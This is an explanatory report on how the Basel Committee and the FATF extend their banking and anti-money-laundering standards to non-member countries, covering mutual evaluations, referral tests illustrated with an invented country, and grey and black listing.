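# How financial standard-setting clubs make their rules binding on non-members

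## The Basel Committee, the FATF and the countries outside them

Two small bodies write the rules that most of the world's banks work under. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much owners' money a bank must have to absorb losses. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Both are clubs, in that a limited membership writes rules it wants other countries to apply too. A non-member, or outsider, is a country or territory that faces a club's rules but has no seat in the body that decides them.

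The Philippines belongs to neither the Basel Committee nor the FATF. In 2000 the FATF put it on an early version of its blacklist, and in 2001 the Philippine Congress passed the country's first law against money laundering, which made banks identify their customers and report large transactions. No treaty obliged the Philippines to follow the FATF's recommendations, and the FATF had no power to fine the country or close its banks. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021), the political scientist Julia Morse studies why governments comply anyway, with the Philippines and Thailand among her cases. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a review of the book, describes pressure that comes largely from inside the country. Foreign banks add scrutiny and cost to payments from a listed jurisdiction, and local bankers, who feel the effects first, press the finance ministry and the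 central bank for new laws.

### The Basel Committee

In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it Deutschmarks that day and were still waiting for the dollars due in return. Franklin National Bank in the United States collapsed the same year. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and is based in Basel, these two failures led the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of leading industrial countries, to create the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. The Committee first met in February 1975.

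The Basel Committee's early work concerned who supervises a bank that operates in two countries. When a Spanish bank owns a bank in Mexico, Spain is the home country and Mexico the host, and each supervisor may assume that the other is paying attention. The Committee's first paper, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility between home and host supervisors. After the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s left large international banks with bad loans and thin reserves, the Committee set out to stop the erosion of bank capital.

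Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so losses eat into it before they reach depositors. A capital requirement sets a floor under it. The 1988 Basel Capital Accord, now known as Basel I, set the floor at 8% of risk-weighted assets, which means that each asset counts according to how risky it is. Take a bank with $100 million of loans to companies and $100 million of home mortgages. The 1988 weights counted a company loan in full and a mortgage at half:

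capital ÷ (1.0 × $100m + 0.5 × $100m) ≥ 8%, so capital ≥ $12m

A rival that needs only $6 million of capital against the same loans can lend more cheaply. The Basel Committee calls this "competitive inequality" in its own history, and removing it was one of the accord's two stated aims, along with stability. The United States and the United Kingdom had already agreed on a common measure in 1987. Members had until the end of 1992 to meet the 8% minimum, and virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the framework, including non-members.

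The Basel Committee took in new members in 2009 and 2014. Its *Organisation and governance* page now lists 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, a term that includes places such as Hong Kong that are not states. South Africa is the only African country among them, and Argentina, Brazil and Mexico are the only Latin American ones. The BIS has suspended the access of Russia's central bank. Non-members including Ghana, Mauritius, the Philippines and Vietnam discuss new proposals at an early stage with several members and international agencies in the Basel Consultative Group. They can argue their case there, but the Committee makes the decisions, and a body of central bank governors and heads of supervision above it decides major matters.

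Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee chooses new members by how much their banking sectors matter to international stability, so a small country cannot earn a seat by regulating its banks well.

### The FATF

Money laundering makes criminal income look lawful. A drug dealer who owns a car wash, for example, can bank drug cash as the day's takings. In 1989 the G7, the seven largest advanced economies of the time, created the FATF with 16 members to combat money laundering as part of the "war on drugs". The Forty Recommendations in its 1990 report set out the laws a state should have and the checks its banks should make, and they have been the core of its work ever since. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the members added terrorist financing to its remit, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

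The FATF had 39 members in 2022, according to Zerden, and 40 according to a 2025 leaflet from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority. Two of these are regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Russia is still a member, but its membership is suspended, and AMLP Forum's *FATF calls for enhanced due diligence and countermeasures* reports that the FATF kept the suspension in place in February 2026. The members meet three times a year in a plenary, which makes every decision to list or delist a country. The secretariat is small, with 65 people when Zerden wrote.

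The FATF has 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions belong to what it calls its Global Network (FATF, 2026), most of them through nine regional bodies modelled on the FATF. Roughly four in five of the jurisdictions committed to the standards therefore have no seat of their own in the plenary.

The Basel Committee and the FATF normally decide by consensus rather than by vote, with members discussing a proposal until none insists on blocking it. Non-members have no standing to block a decision, so saying that they "had no vote" is slightly imprecise. Membership does not protect a country from a bad assessment, though. Türkiye, a FATF member, was on the FATF's list of countries under increased monitoring in 2022.

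Three larger organisations are also involved. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, houses the FATF's secretariat in Paris but does not control it. The OECD also ran its own blacklist of tax havens. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and reviews how well countries supervise their banks. The World Bank lends for development and works with the IMF on many of those reviews in poorer countries.

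### Rules without a treaty

Lawyers call standards of this kind soft law, meaning that they have no treaty force and take legal effect only when a state writes them into its own law. Under its Charter, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force". It relies on its members' promise to put the standards into domestic law by an agreed date. The legal study *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* adds that the Charter is not a treaty and that the Committee has no legal personality, but observes that countries outside the Committee widely implement what it adopts. The FATF is in a similar position. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020*, a commentary on its founding terms, treats the 2012 mandate as a large step towards a formal organisation, though the mandate remained non-binding. Ministers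 made the mandate open-ended in April 2019 (FATF, 2019).

The FATF's standards are not legally binding internationally, but they bind banks once a country writes them into its own law. After the Philippines passed its anti-money-laundering law, a bank in Manila that failed to file a required report faced penalties from Philippine authorities. Some of the content is also backed by a treaty, the 1988 United Nations drug convention, which obliges the states that ratified it to make laundering drug money a crime. The far more detailed list of what banks must ask, record and report comes from the FATF.

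Having no treaty helps a club reach outsiders. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, but a recommendation needs no signature, so a club can address it to every country. ESAAMLG, the regional body for eastern and southern Africa, describes the FATF Recommendations as "intended to be of universal application". Recommendations are also easier to revise. The FATF rewrote its own in 1996, 2001, 2003 and 2012 without any parliament having to ratify the new text, and an outsider that committed itself to the standards in 2000 has had to catch up with each version since. The Basel Committee must publish its draft standards for comment, normally for 90 days, and anyone may respond, but it does not need outsiders' consent.

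### Why the members care what outsiders do

A money launderer needs only one careless bank, as long as that bank can send payments abroad. Banks do this through correspondent accounts, which they hold with banks in other countries. For example, a bank in Kampala with no American branch keeps dollars at a bank in New York. When a Ugandan importer owes money to a supplier in Ohio, the New York bank makes the payment from that account. Criminal money can travel the same way, entering through a bank that doesn't check where it came from and reaching New York as an ordinary transfer between banks. Strict rules in forty countries therefore do limited good if a forty-first is lax and its banks hold correspondent accounts in the others.

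Members also worry about competition. Zerden repeats Morse's point that banks have little profit motive to scrutinize their customers' transactions. Checks cost money and drive some customers away. A government that imposes them on its own banks therefore sends business to banks in places that don't, and its bankers will complain loudly. Capital rules create the same problem, as the example of the $12 million and the $6 million showed.

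The case for reaching every non-member is weaker for capital rules than for the FATF's standards. A weak savings bank in a small country, with no foreign branches and little foreign borrowing, endangers its own depositors but hardly anyone abroad. In line with this, the Basel Committee asks members to apply its standards in full to their internationally active banks, and its Charter lists promoting the standards beyond the membership as one of seven activities. This difference in risk probably explains much of why the FATF has developed far more procedures for dealing with non-members than the Basel Committee has.

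Extending the rules to non-members has limits. Zerden warns that as ordinary banks tighten their checks, criminals may turn to cryptocurrencies or to hawala, a way of sending money through a network of brokers without moving it through a bank.

### When a rule binds an outsider

No law obliges non-members to follow these standards, so a standard is "binding" in practice when the consequences of ignoring it are serious enough that a country applies it anyway. Three tests identify such standards.

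1. Adoption: the country has written the rule into its law or regulations.
2. Application: supervisors, banks and courts act on it.
3. Cost: a country that ignored the rule would lose something because it did so.

Adoption is the easiest to check because anyone can read a statute. The FATF's reviews of countries, called mutual evaluations, separate the first two in much the same way. One part covers whether the required laws exist (technical compliance), and another covers whether they produce results (effectiveness), which assessors judge against eleven outcomes. Cost is the hardest to check because it requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. It also distinguishes pressure from persuasion, since a country may adopt Basel's capital rules because its central bank thinks they are good, in which case the standard has spread without binding anyone.

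Afghanistan passed the first test and failed the other two. It had a law against money laundering and a financial intelligence unit, the office to which banks report suspicious transactions, well before the Taliban retook the country in 2021. By 2022 the US State Department found that the unit was not operating. The FATF responded with what Zerden calls a mild statement, although in those years it put both Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates on its list despite their reform efforts. Afghan banks did lose much of their foreign business after 2021, but sanctions on the Taliban are enough to explain that, and they would have applied even if the unit had been working. The loss therefore does not count under the cost test.

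The same caution applies to the FATF's success figures, which SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, relays in *"Black and grey" lists*. By October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112 of them as having weak systems, and 85 of the 112 had since made the necessary reforms and been removed from the lists. This is strong evidence that countries adopted the rules but weaker evidence that they apply them, since the FATF itself judges when a reform is good enough. It also cannot settle the question of cost, because some of the 85 might have reformed anyway. The figures do not measure how much dirty money the reforms stopped. Morse did not try to measure that either, and by Zerden's account she called it a crucial question for later research.

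### From the club to the outsider

A country that joins one of the FATF's regional bodies commits itself to the Recommendations, and assessors from other countries evaluate it. If the results are poor enough, the FATF plenary may put it on the grey list of jurisdictions that have agreed an action plan and are under increased monitoring. The worst cases go on the black list, and the FATF asks all countries to have their banks take extra care with them or, in extreme cases, to impose countermeasures. A country whose government ignores the FATF may be on a public list within a few years. The FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it says that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. Banks abroad may still become warier, and the listed country's own bankers start to lobby their government. The Basel Committee has no blacklist. It reviews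 how closely its members' rules match its standards, and some members are years behind schedule with the latest version, but it does not grade non-members. Its standards reach them through IMF and World Bank reviews of their financial systems, investors and rating agencies that compare capital ratios, foreign supervisors who decide whether to let their banks open a branch, and central banks that copy the rules because they want them. A government that ignores the Basel standards may first notice the consequences when one of its banks applies for a licence abroad.

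## How non-members are enrolled and evaluated on money-laundering rules

Nine regional bodies connect the FATF with the countries outside it. GIABA covers West Africa, GABAC covers Central Africa, and ESAAMLG covers eastern and southern Africa. MENAFATF covers the Middle East and North Africa, and MONEYVAL covers European countries such as Bulgaria and Monaco. The others are the Asia/Pacific Group, the Caribbean FATF, GAFILAT for Latin America, and the Eurasian Group.

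A country normally joins the body for its region, and a few belong to two. The Democratic Republic of the Congo works with both GABAC and ESAAMLG. Some FATF members also belong to a regional body, as Canada and Singapore do in the Asia/Pacific Group. West Africa's regional body, GIABA, is a specialised institution of the Economic Community of West African States, or ECOWAS (GIABA, 2026). Burkina Faso left ECOWAS in January 2025, but when the FATF removed the country from the grey list that October, the FATF still named GIABA as the body Burkina Faso would keep working with (FATF, 2025).

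A country that joins must commit to the Recommendations, publish the report on its evaluation, and fix the faults it identifies. It must also help evaluate its neighbours by providing assessors.

Under its evaluation procedures, the FATF (2024) sends a country to the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), which runs its listing process, if the country belongs to neither the FATF nor a regional body or fails to publish its evaluation promptly. A very small country outside these bodies may then wait in a pool of low-priority cases, but most governments are better off being evaluated by their neighbours.

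The FATF could not evaluate all 200 jurisdictions itself. Its plenary meets three times a year and normally discusses two or three reports at each meeting, or 36 to 54 in a six-year round, which is enough for its own members. The regional bodies handle the other 160 or so jurisdictions, and each regional plenary debates and adopts the reports on its own members.

The regional bodies use the same assessors' manual, called the Methodology, as the FATF, the IMF and the World Bank, rather than writing their own (FATF, 2022). When the FATF changed its rules in 2022, ESAAMLG revised its own procedures to be consistent with them (ESAAMLG, 2025).

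### Voice in the plenary

The regional bodies are associate members of the FATF, so they receive draft reports on FATF members and can comment on them. Any regional delegation can nominate a country for review by the ICRG. The ICRG does its detailed work in regional subgroups called Joint Groups, each with two chairs, one of whom represents the regional bodies. These roles give the regional bodies influence over individual cases but not the power to block a decision.

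Officials from non-member countries usually attend as part of their regional body's delegation. Under the Guest Initiative, the FATF President invites a few countries to take part under their own flags. Kenya was already a guest when Jamaica and Nigeria joined it in October 2025, and Barbados, Namibia and Thailand first attended as guests in October 2026. According to The Tribune's *First FATF plenary under UK Presidency to take place from October 28-30*, the aim is to bring more regional perspectives into the FATF's work. The FATF removed Nigeria from the grey list at Nigeria's first plenary as a guest. Nigerian officials could follow the discussion and make their case, but the members made the decision. Guests have no right to return without another invitation.

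In February 2026 the FATF plenary agreed on measures to increase the regional bodies' participation. In June the FATF (2026) launched a consultative Global Strategy Group, in which the chairs of the regional bodies meet the FATF President.

### A mutual evaluation from start to finish

The FATF follows the steps below in its own evaluations. Regional bodies run theirs in much the same way, under common rules in the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023).

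The country and the FATF's secretariat agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary that will discuss the report. About seven months before the visit, the FATF President confirms a team of five or six assessors. They are mostly officials from other member countries, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement, and they must first pass a training course. Three reviewers, from countries other than the assessors' own, will read the draft later. Other governments can report how well the country cooperates with their requests for information, and the country may reply. The team then writes a scoping note on which areas to examine most closely. In a country with many casinos and hardly any insurance companies, the team would probably spend more time on the casinos.

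The legal review is desk-based. The country fills in a questionnaire, and the assessors mark each criterion under each Recommendation as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. The country can comment on two drafts before the visit, the second of which contains provisional ratings. Only laws in force by the end of the visit count, which gives a government a strong reason to pass pending bills before then.

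Four months before the visit, the country also submits evidence of results, such as statistics on prosecutions, examples of seized property and accounts of completed cases. The country bears the burden of proof, so an agency with poor records can get a poor rating even for work it did.

The visit lasts about 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings with ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. Assessors can ask to meet bankers without a government official in the room if they think the bankers would otherwise be less open. The host government is responsible for security, including measures against listening devices in the team's meetings. Before leaving, the assessors give officials a written summary of their preliminary findings.

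The plenary takes place at least 29 weeks later. During that time, the country comments on two drafts of the full report, the reviewers comment on the second, and the assessors meet the country's officials face to face to settle what they can. The reviewers cannot change the text. The assessors decide what to do with each comment and must respond to the substantive ones.

The draft evaluation report goes to all members, regional bodies and observers six weeks before the plenary. The plenary spends three or four hours on it, mostly on about five contested issues. It can direct changes only by consensus, so a minister who dislikes a rating needs every member to go along with raising it. The adopted report gets a final check for quality and consistency and is published a couple of months after the plenary.

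In each report, assessors rate the country on each of the 40 Recommendations and, on a separate scale, on each of the 11 outcomes, which cover matters such as whether prosecutors win money-laundering cases and whether the state confiscates criminals' property.

| Rating for a Recommendation | Shortcomings in the law | Rating for an outcome | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | Minor |
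| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | Moderate |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Fundamental |

"Moderate" effectiveness sounds like a pass. It means that the country needs major improvements, and the FATF counts it as a weakness.

The ratings determine how closely the FATF or the regional body monitors the country afterwards. Countries in regular follow-up report on their own progress after three years. Countries in enhanced follow-up do the same, but experts from other countries check their claims. One non-compliant rating or one low outcome is enough to put a country in enhanced follow-up, so being there carries little stigma. The weakest countries go to the ICRG.

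### What the fifth round changed

The FATF started its fifth round of evaluations in 2024 and adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. It adopted seven more by the end of October 2026, including one on Austria by an IMF-led team and one on the United States.

Earlier rounds took ten years on average, and the current one should take six. The legal review now concentrates on Recommendations where the country's law or the FATF's standard has changed, which leaves more time to assess results. The trade publication AML Intelligence reports that evaluations now assess banks and other financial firms separately from businesses such as estate agents and casinos, so strong banking supervision can no longer hide weak supervision elsewhere.

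Each report also comes with a roadmap of Key Recommended Actions, normally no more than two or three for each weak outcome. A country has three years to carry them out. According to the FATF (2022), a country that fails to do so automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern.

The shorter cycle should make it harder for a government to relax once the assessors have gone. It also requires about two-thirds more evaluations a year than a ten-year cycle, and the FATF has had to press its members to lend enough experts. Any member that has not supplied its share by June 2031 must pay a charge.

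### A worked example

Tarova is an invented lower-middle-income country that belongs to a regional body and has no seat in the FATF. Its assessors find it compliant with 6 Recommendations, largely compliant with 21, partially compliant with 11 and non-compliant with 2. They rate it substantial on 2 of the 11 outcomes, moderate on 7 and low on 2.

Under the FATF's procedures, a country can be referred to the ICRG if it meets any one of four tests. One test covers only six core Recommendations, which require a country to make money laundering a crime (3), make terrorist financing a crime (5), freeze terrorists' assets (6), and have its banks identify customers (10), keep records (11) and report suspicious transactions (20). Tarova is partially compliant with 5 and 6 and does better on the other four. The thresholds here are those of October 2024, so applying them to a real country would require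 checking for later amendments.

| Test for referral | Tarova's ratings | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more Recommendations partially or non-compliant | 13 | No |
| 3 or more of the six core Recommendations partially or non-compliant | 2 | No |
| 9 or more outcomes moderate or low, with at least 2 low | 9, with 2 low | Yes |
| 6 or more outcomes low | 2 | No |

Tarova goes to the ICRG because of its results; its laws alone would not have sent it there. If the assessors had rated just one of the two low outcomes as moderate, Tarova would have met none of the tests and gone into enhanced follow-up, with three years to improve. Instead it may have only twelve months, known as the observation period, before the ICRG judges its progress. How long Tarova gets can therefore depend on whether five or six people think, say, that its prosecutors bring enough laundering cases.

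The ICRG gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion of broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits). Tarova has $14 billion, so it goes into active review. With $8 billion, it would normally wait in the pool while its regional body checked its progress. If Tarova were on the United Nations list of least developed countries, the ICRG could agree to leave it in the pool as a low risk. If the ICRG didn't agree, Tarova would normally get two years instead of one.

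Tarova's lack of a FATF seat also affects its roadmap, the list of actions that its regional plenary adopted along with the report. A Joint Group can propose changes to the roadmap for the FATF plenary to adopt, whereas a FATF member in the same position keeps the roadmap that came with its report. If Tarova does not complete enough of the actions in time, it may be put on the grey list.

### Choices in the design

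The FATF relies mainly on peer evaluators, who are serving officials from other governments. They know from experience how a supervisor's or prosecutor's office works, their own governments pay their salaries, and they take home what they learn. An assessed government may also take criticism better from someone whose country faces the same test. Professional assessors would probably rate more evenly because they would see many more countries, and their careers would not depend on a government with its own diplomatic interests. The FATF also uses some professionals, expecting the IMF or the World Bank to lead about one evaluation of a FATF member each year, though the plenary must still approve the report. For a club with a small budget, peers backed by a permanent secretariat seem a reasonable compromise.

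A club must also choose between one standard and several. A single standard leaves no easier category for a country to argue its way into, and it lets a bank in Frankfurt compare the ratings of two countries it knows little about. But in a small, poor state, a finance ministry with a handful of trained officials may have to assign them to rules for industries the country barely has. The FATF keeps one set of Recommendations and asks assessors to give more weight to larger risks, which helps, although the country still has to answer for all 40.

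The remaining choice is whether to judge laws or results. Two teams reading the same statute will usually reach similar conclusions, and the government knows exactly what to amend. But a statute can go unused. Results are closer to what the club wants but much harder to judge. If a country has few money-laundering convictions, its police may be idle or it may have little laundering to find. The FATF is right to rate both, because countries rated only on their laws could pass them without enforcing them. But its ratings of results are then both the most consequential and the most open to dispute.

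### How evaluations go wrong

Evaluations need many experts. In a handout on the fifth round, the FATF calls the work "complex and time-consuming". If the regional bodies used teams of five, their 160 or so evaluations would require filling about 800 assessor places per round. In a poor region, the officials qualified to fill them are often the same people who run their own country's system, and working on a neighbour's report takes them away from that job.

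Weak reports seem to be a known problem. The FATF's procedures allow other bodies to object before the plenary if a report, including one of the FATF's own, has "significant problems of quality or consistency". Under the same procedures, assessors should also consider correcting significant errors in a country's previous report "to protect the FATF brand". Such corrections matter more in the fifth round, because a rating can carry over when neither the law nor the standard has changed, so an overgenerous rating may survive unless someone reopens it.

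Peer assessors can be lenient for political reasons. An assessor may go easy on a country whose officials will soon evaluate the assessor's own, or a government may want a favour in an unrelated negotiation. Rival governments may be tempted to be too harsh. The FATF requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and brings in reviewers from other countries, and the consensus rule makes it difficult to raise a rating at the last minute. But drafts and internal discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot see which ratings changed before publication or count how often pressure worked.

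A government can also hire consultants who know the evaluation criteria to draft a law that addresses each one and to coach officials for their interviews. Such preparation is legitimate, and the regional bodies encourage it. In WAM's *MENAFATF 42nd Plenary concludes in Rabat* (2026), MENAFATF's president says that its next phase will put more emphasis on members' readiness for the coming round of evaluations. Preparation can improve supervision, as when a bank supervisor learns to inspect banks properly because assessors are coming. It becomes a problem if the new habits end with the visit. Assessors are more likely to notice that the habits are temporary if they question the staff who handle cases as well as the head of the agency, and the FATF asks countries to make such staff available.

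### Tailored assessments for low-capacity countries

In October 2026 the FATF plenary, having just finished a project on the difficulties low-capacity countries face, agreed to introduce tailored assessments for them. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported that these assessments are meant to let the countries put high-impact reforms first, in line with their risks. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quoted FATF President Giles Thomson as saying that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low. At that rate, a typical country in the group would have about nine low outcomes out of eleven, and six are enough for referral. The test therefore cannot distinguish a poor country that is making an effort from one that is not.

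Thomson said that the standards would stay the same, but the reported decision leaves open what assessors will do differently. A country whose dirty money comes mostly from bribes for mining licences would gain more from a short report on bribery, company ownership and prosecutions than from a long one that also covers cryptocurrency exchanges it doesn't have. But foreign banks may treat a tailored rating as inferior, and governments just above the capacity cutoff will ask why they face the full test. If assessors stop rating some of the outcomes, the FATF will need new referral tests for countries with tailored assessments, because the existing tests count weaknesses across all 40 Recommendations and 11 outcomes.

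## How a country is put on a FATF list and how it gets off

The FATF named its first offenders long before it had the referral tests that Tarova met. In February 2000 it published 25 criteria for identifying a "non-cooperative" country or territory, including bank secrecy that foreign investigators could not get past and companies whose real owners nobody recorded. That June it named 15 places: the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, the Cook Islands, Dominica, Israel, Lebanon, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Niue, Panama, the Philippines, Russia, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. In 2001 it added Egypt, Grenada, Guatemala, Hungary, Indonesia, Myanmar, Nigeria and Ukraine. None of the 23 was a FATF member at the time. Several of the small islands were also on the list of tax havens that the OECD published in June 2000.

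FATF members threatened to tell their banks to restrict business with the places on the list, and most of the listed governments moved fast. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama got off within a year. The Philippine president signed the country's 2001 anti-money-laundering law one day before a FATF deadline. The FATF called for countermeasures against only Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Nauru had licensed hundreds of offshore banks that existed only on paper. The FATF removed Myanmar, the last country on the list, in October 2006.

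The exercise had succeeded by the FATF's own measure, since all 23 listed governments had changed their laws. But those governments had never agreed to the criteria, which the FATF had applied only to non-members. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank, to which most of the 23 belonged, agreed to start assessing countries against the FATF standards on condition that the FATF hold off on further rounds of listing. The FATF added no more names to that list.

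The FATF published the first lists under its present process in February 2010, after the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for them. Countries, including FATF members, now normally undergo an evaluation against the published Recommendations before they can be listed. A government also gets the chance to agree on a plan before the FATF calls for action against it.

### From referral to removal

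When the observation period ends, the Joint Group for the region reviews what the country has done since its evaluation, and the country's officials can argue their case in person. If too much remains undone, the FATF sets an action plan with deadlines and asks for a high-level political commitment, usually from a minister. The country then goes on the grey list. A government that refuses to commit risks going straight to the black list.

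Listed countries report on their progress before each plenary, though a country with no immediate deadline may skip a report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026. Once the FATF judges that a country has substantially completed its plan, it sends a team to check that the reforms have started to work and that the government still backs them. The plenary then decides whether to remove the country from the list.

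Côte d'Ivoire took two years and five days. GIABA, its regional body, had evaluated it in 2023, and the FATF put it on the grey list on 25 October 2024. The reforms that the FATF (2026) later credited to the country fall into six areas:

1. Working with foreign authorities on laundering and terrorist-financing cases.
2. Supervising banks, and businesses such as estate agents, according to their risk.
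3. Verifying who owns companies and penalising violations.
4. Getting financial intelligence to the police and having them use it.
5. Showing a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions.
6. Strengthening the system for freezing terrorists' assets.

Only the last item in Côte d'Ivoire's action plan is mainly a matter of legal drafting. The fifth is the easiest to count and probably the easiest to game, although the FATF also wanted the cases to match the country's main risks. On 19 June 2026 the FATF found the plan substantially complete. After the on-site visit, it removed the country from its list on 30 October, as allAfrica (2026) reported. Côte d'Ivoire now returns to monitoring by GIABA.

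Other recent exits took between 20 months (Algeria) and four years (the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The visit requirement can also keep a country on the list for reasons outside its control. Syria and Yemen made their commitments in February 2010, and in June 2014 the FATF determined that both had completed their plans. The security situation has kept it from ever sending a team to check, so both are still on the grey list twelve years later.

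Myanmar committed to a plan in February 2020, a year before the military seized power, and the plan expired in September 2021 with no progress on most items. In October 2022 the FATF moved Myanmar to the black list, where it will stay until it completes the whole plan.

### What each list asks of other states

Enhanced due diligence means that a bank examines a customer or payment more closely and continues the business if it is satisfied. Countermeasures limit or end the business itself. In its black list, the FATF "calls on" its members to act and "urges" non-members to do so (*High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, 2025 and 2026).

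| Status | What the FATF asks of other states | Countries, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Take the findings into account when judging risk; no call for enhanced due diligence | 18 |
| Black list, enhanced due diligence | Monitor business relationships more closely, in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
| Black list, countermeasures | Restrict or end business | Iran, North Korea |

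The FATF asks for different countermeasures against North Korea and Iran. It wants states to end all correspondent relationships with North Korean banks and close any branches those banks have abroad. For Iran, it wants states to ban new correspondent relationships and review existing ones. In January 2026 Iran told the FATF that it had ratified two United Nations conventions, on organised crime and on terrorist financing. The FATF found Iran's reservations to them "overly broad" and kept the countermeasures.

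### How a list becomes a duty for a bank

Recommendation 19 obliges each country to require enhanced due diligence from its banks when the FATF calls for it, and to be able to apply countermeasures. Since assessors rate every country on Recommendation 19, a non-member that ignores the black list hurts its own evaluation. Kenya, itself on the grey list, is therefore expected to act against Iran.

Countries write the duty to apply extra checks into their law in different ways. In the European Union, the duty follows almost automatically from a FATF listing. The European Commission keeps its own legal list of high-risk countries outside the EU, and since 2020 it has used both FATF lists as its starting point. When a customer or transaction is linked to a country on the EU list, banks must ask more about the customer and the source of the money, get approval from senior management and monitor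 the relationship more closely. European banks must therefore apply these checks to grey-listed countries on the EU list, although the FATF says it does not call for them.

The EU list also lags behind the FATF's. The FATF removed Panama in October 2023, but Panama stayed on the EU list until 2025, partly because the European Parliament had blocked an earlier update. Because the EU list covers only countries outside the EU, Bulgaria's three years on the FATF grey list created no duty to apply extra checks, while Monaco's grey-listing did. From July 2027, an EU regulation will reserve the full set of measures for black-listed countries and allow checks tailored to specific weaknesses for grey-listed ones.

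In the United States, a FATF listing is mostly one factor in a bank's own judgement. After the October 2026 plenary, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, told banks they should "consider" the FATF's stance when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). According to the National Law Review (2026), the binding duties come from American law, so a grey listing does not by itself require enhanced checks on every customer with a link to the country, and a removal does not lift any sanctions. Enhanced checks are mandatory for some foreign banks' correspondent accounts. Under the Patriot Act of 2001, one trigger is a banking licence from a country that an international body, with American agreement, has designated "noncooperative", a term that dates from the first blacklist.

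Regulators elsewhere pass the lists on with varying force. In Britain, HM Treasury (2026) refers firms to the Money Laundering Regulations, including for their foreign branches and subsidiaries. Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026) reports that India's central bank tells the firms it regulates that the FATF's statements do not bar legitimate trade with the countries named. Japan's order on criminal proceeds singles out Iran and North Korea for stricter checks, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese report. The order does not name Myanmar, which is on the same black list.

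The European approach of automatic incorporation gives a list legal force on the day a regulation changes, but the club loses control over how severe the consequences are. The American approach of leaving the response to banks keeps it proportionate in principle but makes it hard to predict.

### Who gets listed

These 18 countries and territories were on the grey list at the end of November 2026, each shown with the month it made its commitment to the FATF.

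| Region | Grey list |
|---|---|
| Africa | Angola (October 2024), Cameroon (June 2023), Kenya (February 2024), South Sudan (June 2021) |
| Middle East | Iraq (June 2026), Kuwait (February 2026), Lebanon (October 2024), Syria (February 2010), Yemen (February 2010) |
| Asia and the Pacific | Laos (February 2025), Nepal (February 2025), Papua New Guinea (February 2026), Vietnam (June 2023) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Bolivia (June 2025), British Virgin Islands (June 2025), Haiti (June 2021), Venezuela (June 2024) |
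| Europe | Bosnia and Herzegovina (June 2026) |

Most of the listed countries are low- or middle-income, with Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands the clear exceptions. None has its own seat in the FATF. Members have been listed in the past, including Argentina, Iceland, South Africa and Türkiye, but no G7 country ever has.

The referral tests don't measure how much dirty money passes through a country. In 2016 assessors rated the United States non-compliant on four Recommendations and low on one outcome, which was preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. Those ratings were far from the threshold for referral, even though anonymous American companies were useful to launderers all over the world. South Sudan handles a tiny share of the world's payments but fails almost all of the assessment.

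Africa's share of the grey list has fallen since mid-2025, when it had 12 of the 24 places. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left in October 2025 (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025). Algeria and Namibia followed in June 2026, then Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, leaving four African countries on the list.

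In October 2024 the FATF also changed whom it reviews first, to spare the poorest countries. It raised the broad-money threshold for priority review from $5 billion to $10 billion and stopped giving priority to the least developed countries unless it sees a significant risk. It has listed eight places since that plenary. Laos and Nepal, both least developed countries with evaluations from 2023, were added in February 2025. None of the six added since then is a least developed country. Six cases are too few to prove that the change is working, but they suggest it may be. As of the October 2026 plenary, six of the 18 places on the list were still least developed countries: Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen.

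### Where politics comes in

Countries are referred on the basis of tests, but FATF members decide almost everything after that by consensus and in private, which gives governments room to bargain. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said publicly that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts. Ukraine has asked the FATF more than once to blacklist Russia. The FATF has suspended Russia's membership but has not listed Russia. The European Commission added Russia to the EU's own list in December 2025.

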